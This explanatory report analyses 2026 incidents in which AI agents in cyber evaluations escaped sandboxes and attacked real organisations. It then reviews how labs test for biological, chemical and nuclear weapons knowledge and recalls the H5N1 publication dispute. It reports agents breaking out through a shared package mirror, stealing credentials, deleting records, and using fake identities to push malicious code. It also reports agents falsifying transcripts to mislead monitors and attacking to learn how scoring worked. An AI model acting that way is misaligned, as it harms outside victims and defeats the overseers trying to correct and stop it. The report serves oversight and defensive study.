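Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cyber evaluations had acted against real people or companies. OpenAI had relied on sandboxes with no direct internet access, and its agents broke out through a service that the sandboxes shared. Anthropic believed that a partner's test environment had no internet connection, but it did. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and expected them to use it only to download tools.

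### OpenAI: a boundary that agents broke

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network connections separately. Some workloads could fetch web pages through a cache with central rules, but agents in the hacking test, ExploitGym, had no direct route to the internet. They got out through the package mirror.

OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May, agents in other research runs used the mirror to get online, and at about that time an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the mirror. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

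The agents kept using the mirror so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the mirror, blocked the known weak points and reported the flaw to the vendor. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July, because OpenAI had fixed particular flaws but still let the agents reach a service with internet access.

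Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took passwords and keys for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of its systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

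Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which was a customer, asked whether its data had been affected. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around the mirror. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own cloud systems.

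On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its break-in. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in 12 days after they got online and nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

The day before, agents based on a different model had found keys that earlier agents left in the mirror's storage, and had used them to regain administrator access.

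### Anthropic and Irregular: a path believed closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which the models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had used an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed was closed.

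The most serious harm came from four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later reported that it also deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

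Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed the activity.

In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, it found some that its first search had missed, including one of a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). The discovery raised the total to seven runs in four incidents, and the longest delay in detection from about three months to about seven months.

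Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Each of the seven runs had involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow alarm on outgoing traffic could have interrupted them.

Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The Information reported that the model also altered that company's internal environment, but Meta has not confirmed this. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed an incident in Irregular's environment, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

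Irregular maintains that these disclosures all concern the same issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, so they would count as one failure that affected three developers. But Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, so the open connection seems to have affected more than one test.

### AISI: access granted on purpose

AISI ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times, on an existing simulated network and a new one, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

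In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

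The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but detection had taken about three days and depended partly on luck. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

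### Detection and harm compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed control | Sandboxes with no direct internet access | A test environment with no internet access | Agents would use the internet only for their task |
| Actual state | The shared package mirror gave agents a way online | The internet connection was open | Some agents acted against real people |
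| Who detected it | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | AISI's security team |
| Delay | 12 days from internet access to the link with Hugging Face | About three months for the April case and seven for the January one | About three days, then under an hour to contain it |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, private code and data; partial control of production systems | Break-ins at outside organisations; exposed credentials and personal data; deleted records | None found, though agents tried to deceive real people |

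Anthropic's first search found that six of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure was 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic's total covers every run that might have had internet access, and probably few of them did. Anthropic's rate should therefore not reassure a facility that wants to know how often an agent will misuse an open connection. AISI's rate may be too high as a general estimate, since it comes from one difficult challenge and some agents built on what others had left behind.

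### Repairs to networks

OpenAI now blocks high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cache that serves particular needs. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and having unreleased models try to break out of them. Anthropic also paused cyber tests of unreleased models by outside testers until the testers had agreed to new security practices.

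These repairs deal with different faults. Checking that the network was closed would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environment. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the weakness was in a supporting service. AISI's network was working as intended, so AISI had to change its decision to allow open access.

Even a short list of approved sites can give a model too much access. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reach few websites besides GitHub, which testers had left open for software maintenance. The test's answers were on GitHub, and the model copied them. The copying harmed nobody, but it made the model's score useless as a measure of hacking ability.

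### Live monitoring

Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

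OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the attack if staff had then stopped the runs, which they did not do after the June alert.

Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led them to treat the run as putting nobody at risk. Both companies were testing on incidents they had already studied, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar misbehaviour.

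Transcripts can also be wrong about what an agent did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's 2026 review of the Hugging Face attack, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, replacing the command they ran with a different one. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to do this affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless they refer to different copies of the record. Either way, a facility would be safer recording commands and network traffic from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit the record.

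Network and system monitoring also has the better record so far. Unusual system activity and outgoing data triggered the alerts that led OpenAI and AISI to stop their tests in July, and neither alert depended on what an agent wrote about its intentions.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

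Under the new rule, the person on call has to decide whether an alert is genuine, not whether the run can continue. On 27 June, staff knew that the alert was genuine but judged that the run could continue. The rule would have required them to pause it. If the rule had also covered the security alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:00, before agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. The rule will sometimes make staff pause harmless runs, but a pause, unlike a break-in, can be reversed.

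Staff also need to know everything that is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved. They then found another version from that family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by model or task. Its response plan will also specify who may order a pause and who may approve a restart.

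### Operational error or model behaviour?

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not intend. Its misleading prompts seemed to explain why the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards continuing.

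The change of view rests partly on experiments in which staff edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from points partway through its transcript. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped on its own during the real incident, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

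AISI's results also suggest that the choice of model matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. Differences between the models probably do not explain the whole gap, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

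Irregular takes the opposite view of its own incident, arguing that the company's website was so poorly secured that most leading models could have broken in, so the case shows nothing notable about any one of them. That is a fair point about their hacking ability, but it doesn't explain why some models kept going after recognising that a target was real. Irregular also has an interest in shifting attention away from the models, since its customers make them.

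Impossible or broken tasks contributed to the failures at all three organisations. Besides OpenAI's unsolved tasks and AISI's faulty instructions, there were several Anthropic incidents in which the model could not reach its intended target and looked for another. Broken tasks help to explain why agents looked for a way around the rules, but not why they would attack outsiders once they found one.

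Training may explain some of that willingness. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing the systems around it, and that it did so more often as training went on. Anthropic tested the link more directly by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations, which supports a link between rewarded cheating and later attacks but does not establish how much that link contributed to the real incidents.

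The operational explanation is the most useful one for a facility, because a facility can close a connection before a test begins but can't correct a model's behaviour before measuring it. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Newer models may not justify looser controls. In Anthropic's re-creation of a broken hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate would be far too high for a facility to rely on the model to avoid harmful actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.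 If they behave better because they detect the test, the improvement could disappear on real systems.

### What outside reviewers could examine

The fullest independent review is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

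OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed the scoring system would also check whether they had used the intended method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to fool. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

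METR's review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned repairs, so it explains little about why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the redactions did not affect its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

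METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and depends on good relations with developers. It acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Its findings seem credible partly because it admits this, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would not face the same pressure.

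Anthropic has since agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI has said it also intends to work with METR on a review. METR has its own stake in the subject because it runs evaluations too. In an August security update (METR, 2026), it reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### The regulatory response

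OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission by 31 July. Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted senior officials as saying that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The office was adding 38 staff, according to Fortune (2026), and the Commission may interview company employees during an investigation.

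In October, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

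The Commission also wants to know whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU. A further episode may be relevant. Reuters, as cited by PYMNTS, reported that in the spring OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German website and used it to communicate with one another. The Commission has since confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI.

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that such incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act might also cover one model involved in an attack but not another involved in the same attack. OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. A broad research exemption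 could therefore leave the more dangerous model with less oversight.

The United States has relied on voluntary measures. According to ComplexDiscovery, an executive order signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models, but does not authorise mandatory licensing. Contracts may decide who pays for damage when an outside tester makes a mistake, but the companies have not published the relevant terms.

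## Testing for biological and chemical weapons knowledge

Unlike exploit code, a plan for a biological or chemical weapon can't cause harm by itself, so evaluators who test for this knowledge worry less about where the model runs than about what it writes. They try to learn how dangerous a model is while having it write as little usable content as possible. They use five main kinds of test, listed from least to most hazardous.

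| Test | What it measures | Dangerous material it creates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Knowledge, including how to fix failed experiments | The questions with their correct answers | Whether anyone could use the knowledge |
| Proxy tasks on harmless organisms | Ability to do similar work | Methods that may also work on a dangerous organism | Difficulties peculiar to the dangerous organism |
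| Separate steps | Whether the model can get past one known obstacle | Partial instructions | Whether the steps work together |
| Expert grading of full plans | Whether a plan is complete and plausible | The plan, the marking guide and the graders' comments | Hands-on skill, materials and equipment |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Whether people do better practical work with the model | Transcripts, physical samples and people with new skills | Help to experts, and the effect of newer models |

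The order is approximate. A laboratory trial with a real weapon would be the most dangerous test, because success would mean making the weapon. Designers substitute harmless materials, and the documents left by such a trial may be less dangerous than a set of full plans.

### Written questions

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model with several sets of written questions before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard questions about practical laboratory work. Experts score 21.6 per cent. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, so question sets are quick enough to inform a decision about a particular model.

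Such a high score is hard to interpret. The experts who score 21.6 per cent can do laboratory work, so a model that scores nearly three times as high is not three times as able to produce a virus. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in these question sets no longer reveal anything about what new models can do. The harder tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains have been concentrated in those that researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

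Testers can also give the questions to people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with a model answered about 17 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for novices who had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, access to the model multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. This shows that novices can get expert-level information out of a model, which a test of the model alone does not show. It still doesn't measure whether they could carry out the work in a laboratory.

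A question set that tests refusals can create even less material that is dangerous, because the model passes by writing nothing useful. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the BioTIER set as 542 prompts in three tiers: topics that nobody should get help with, topics for verified researchers, and ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. But a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that day, since SecureBio found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. When a model fails to refuse, the tester also has an answer that may be dangerous.

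Evaluators withhold question sets because the correct answers may help an attacker and because a model that saw the questions in training may score well from memory. OpenAI has tried to rule out memory by using unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. The test is small, and each result stops guarding against memorization once its owner publishes it.

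An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's own service sends the questions to that developer, even if they have never been published online. The developer's next model could learn the questions, so the evaluator needs either an agreement that the developer will not store or train on them, or an arrangement like the double-blind one that the Singapore Consensus recommends.

### Harmless organisms and separate steps

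In a proxy test, the evaluator replaces the dangerous organism with a harmless one and keeps the rest of the work as similar as possible. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of one such test, in which the company Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The project involved three harmless organisms, and the model also had to plan how to check its own results.

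The value of a proxy test depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and nobody can fully confirm the resemblance without doing the dangerous task. An organism chosen for its safety may be easier to work with, in which case the test overstates the danger. It may also lack the obstacle that stops most attackers.

A test's output can be more dangerous than the organism used in it. SecureBio tested whether an agent could get orders past DNA suppliers' safety checks. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to dangerous inputs. The same problem arises when evaluators deliberately use a harmless input as a proxy, so a specialist should review the transcripts before anyone treats them as safe.

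Another approach is to test the real obstacles separately and never combine the results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory robot. The experimenters tried one routine procedure in a real laboratory, and it worked all three times. They suggest that the model had done worse in simulation because it did not always check its own work, whereas in the laboratory they kept showing it the error messages until the instructions ran. A simulated test can therefore understate what a model would do for a patient user.

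Scores on separate steps are not enough to work out how often someone would complete all of them. While planning the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assumed that novices without AI would succeed at three steps 53, 58.5 and 42 per cent of the time. If the steps were independent, 13 per cent of novices (0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42) would complete all three. But people who are good at one step are often good at the next. Hong and colleagues assumed a moderate correlation between two of the steps, which raised the figure to 18.8 per cent. In the trial, 6.6 per cent of novices without AI completed all three.

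When evaluators deliberately test steps separately, this protects people only while the partial instructions are kept apart. A reader with access to the whole archive might be able to combine them. Statistical tables carry a similar risk, since two tables can each pass a privacy check but together expose someone.

### Who grades a full plan

A full plan shows whether a model can connect the steps, but it is also the document an attacker would most want. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices each wrote a plan for producing a dangerous virus, ten using Reflection's Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, a rival. The marking guide listed 14 elements that a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory. Nobody had laboratory access, so the trial left out practical skill, troubleshooting and the difficulty of getting materials.

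The trial is too weak to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help. Both groups had a model, so the trial did not measure what novices could do with the internet alone. Reflection itself says that the results were not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier. CSET points to an earlier study of attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a model. With ten people in a group, one unusually able participant can hide or create a difference. The trial could at most have shown whether Beam was much more helpful than Kimi K3.

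*Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives average scores on a virology task that range from 27 per cent for a control group to 68 per cent for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The plans that people wrote with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an older model. Counting failures gives a better idea than a pass or fail grade of how far a plan is from working, but it requires graders to find every serious mistake.

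Only someone who could recognise a workable plan can grade one, so a facility can't give the job to general staff and has few people to choose from. Two experts with experience of defending against chemical weapons carried out the chemical tests that *Section 2* describes, so half the evidence depended on each expert's judgement. Adding graders makes the result more reliable, but it also exposes more people to the plans.

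Evaluators can limit what graders write and learn. They can ask graders to mark each element without explaining how to fix it, and give each grader only the part that matches their expertise, although nobody would then notice if two sound parts didn't fit together. With an AI grader, people would not see most of the plans, but experts would first have to compare its marks with their own on a sample. The marking guide needs the same protection as the plans, because a list of everything a successful plan must contain is useful to someone writing one.

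### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which is the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with practical work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

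Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and participants had to identify the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further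 before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial's results are consistent with the models giving no benefit or a modest one, and are evidence mainly against a very large one. Its designers expected completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

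Active Site kept the hazard low by choosing harmless materials and biologically unrelated tasks, so that someone who completed all five would still not have the parts of a dangerous virus. This also made the trial less realistic, as participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had seats on the board. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the trial began, which left little room for a funder to influence how they reported it.

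Researchers from SecureBio and RAND used the trial's months of conversations between novices and unfiltered models to work out why the AI group had failed. For one task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

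Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They did not repeat the trial, and someone who chose the right materials might still have failed for another reason. Even so, the 2025 result offers little reassurance about current models, because it depended partly on errors that developers have since fixed.

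Laboratory trials are too slow to test each new model before its release. According to METR (2026), one trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading question set, and took four people more than a year. METR thinks later trials could be quicker. The best use of a trial may be to calibrate quicker tests. If a facility gave the same people written questions, a planning exercise and practical tasks, it could learn how well a rise in one score predicts a rise in the others.

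Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean would also help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The top of the 2025 trial's range is about half that improvement.

Novices are also no longer the only concern. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision from outside the company, notes that Anthropic's assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or speed up experts. A trial with undergraduates cannot measure either ability. Trials with experts are likely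 to be more hazardous, because experts can turn incomplete advice into something that works.

### When the answers are state secrets

Most biological knowledge is public, and evaluators largely decide for themselves how to restrict what a model adds to it. American law leaves them much less choice about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. A chatbot's correct answer to a question about nuclear weapon design could therefore be Restricted Data, although lawyers disagree about how far the rule binds private citizens.

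A developer can't properly test a model for biological and chemical weapons knowledge on its own. Its staff generally lack the clearance to see the correct answers, so they can't tell a dangerous response from a mistaken one. Any accurate answers would also be on computers that the government hasn't approved for classified information. The practical solution is to test the model at a government facility, where cleared specialists ask the questions on approved computers and officials decide what may leave.

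The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's models in a top secret environment in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in such an environment. These environments take time to set up, but the government is building more capacity. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system authorised to process Secret/Restricted Data across its whole enterprise. The system will connect NNSA's laboratories and support AI research, and could in principle also host evaluations.

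Anthropic did not publish what NNSA found, so outsiders cannot tell how much relevant knowledge the models contained. But after a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

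The two sides then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or customers' conversations. Anthropic generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms.

The absence of false alarms in the test is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags benign conversations. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, which implies that about 73 per cent were harmful. A set of 300 would then include only about 80 benign prompts, and a classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of benign conversations would have a one in 20 chance of getting through 80 without an error. Real conversations are overwhelmingly benign, so even a low error rate could produce many false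 alarms. Once the classifier was in use, it did flag some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a further review step to clear them. Testing on artificial prompts lets both sides keep their secrets, but it is a poor substitute for testing on real conversations.

An evaluation that only one government can run also depends on good relations with that government. If a developer's nuclear evaluations stop for political reasons, it has no private laboratory to turn to. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

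Classified facilities also have no special protection against the model itself, because their rules are designed mainly to keep out people without clearance. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), other agencies had tested Mythos against classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said that it broke into almost all of them within hours. A facility that gives a model tools as well as questions needs the same isolation as a cyber test, even if its network is classified.

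### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have no equivalent of Restricted Data for most of their work, and they learned in 2011 how hard it is to restrict a result once it exists. Two groups had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills people who catch it, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. By the time the government asked for advice on the risks of publication, the groups had finished their experiments and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

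The question went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts. Its members spent five and a half weeks on it, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November 2011, they advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. They wanted governments to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain. But they feared that the full papers would help a terrorist. They were also worried about an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

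The advice created a new problem, because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to want the details and nobody had a system for sharing them only with those officials. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, records that the World Health Organization (WHO) said in a December statement that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic preparedness. In February 2012, the WHO held a meeting where the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and the scientists then revised both papers.

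The board met again in March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority now thought the papers would not directly enable misuse, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that American censorship of useful health information would damage international cooperation.

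The six dissenters read the same paper and concluded that Fouchier's data would "immediately and directly" enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits, arguing that surveillance systems were too slow to catch such a virus before it spread, and that wild viruses might evolve in some other way, so watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. Board member Michael Osterholm later wrote to NIH criticising how the board had reached its decision, according to The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that the government nevertheless accepted the advice in April. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

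The reversal does not prove that redaction can never work, because the board changed its mind partly after learning more about the viruses. If the new data had made them look worse, it might have kept recommending redaction. But it would still have lacked a safe way to share the details with the people who needed them, which both sides of the vote called for. Eighteen specialists also could not agree on whether a finished paper was dangerous, even after months of argument and a meeting with its authors, so an evaluation team that has to judge an unfamiliar protocol in an afternoon should expect to be wrong sometimes.

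The board concluded that researchers should identify such risks early, rather than when a manuscript is ready. Evaluators are in a better position to do this than Fouchier and Kawaoka were, because the scientists' methods were part of their discovery, whereas an evaluator usually needs to know only whether the model can do something. The team can decide before a run which result would settle the question, and stop the model when it reaches that result. It can also start with written questions or a harmless proxy, in case these already give a clear answer. If a model can't get past the first obstacle on a fair test, the team may not need to ask it for the whole plan.

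## Testing for illegal imagery

A team that tests whether an image generator will depict child sexual abuse may commit a crime as soon as the model produces such an image, even in a secure facility. This differs from testing for weapons knowledge, where a team can usually keep a dangerous plan lawfully if it keeps the plan secure.

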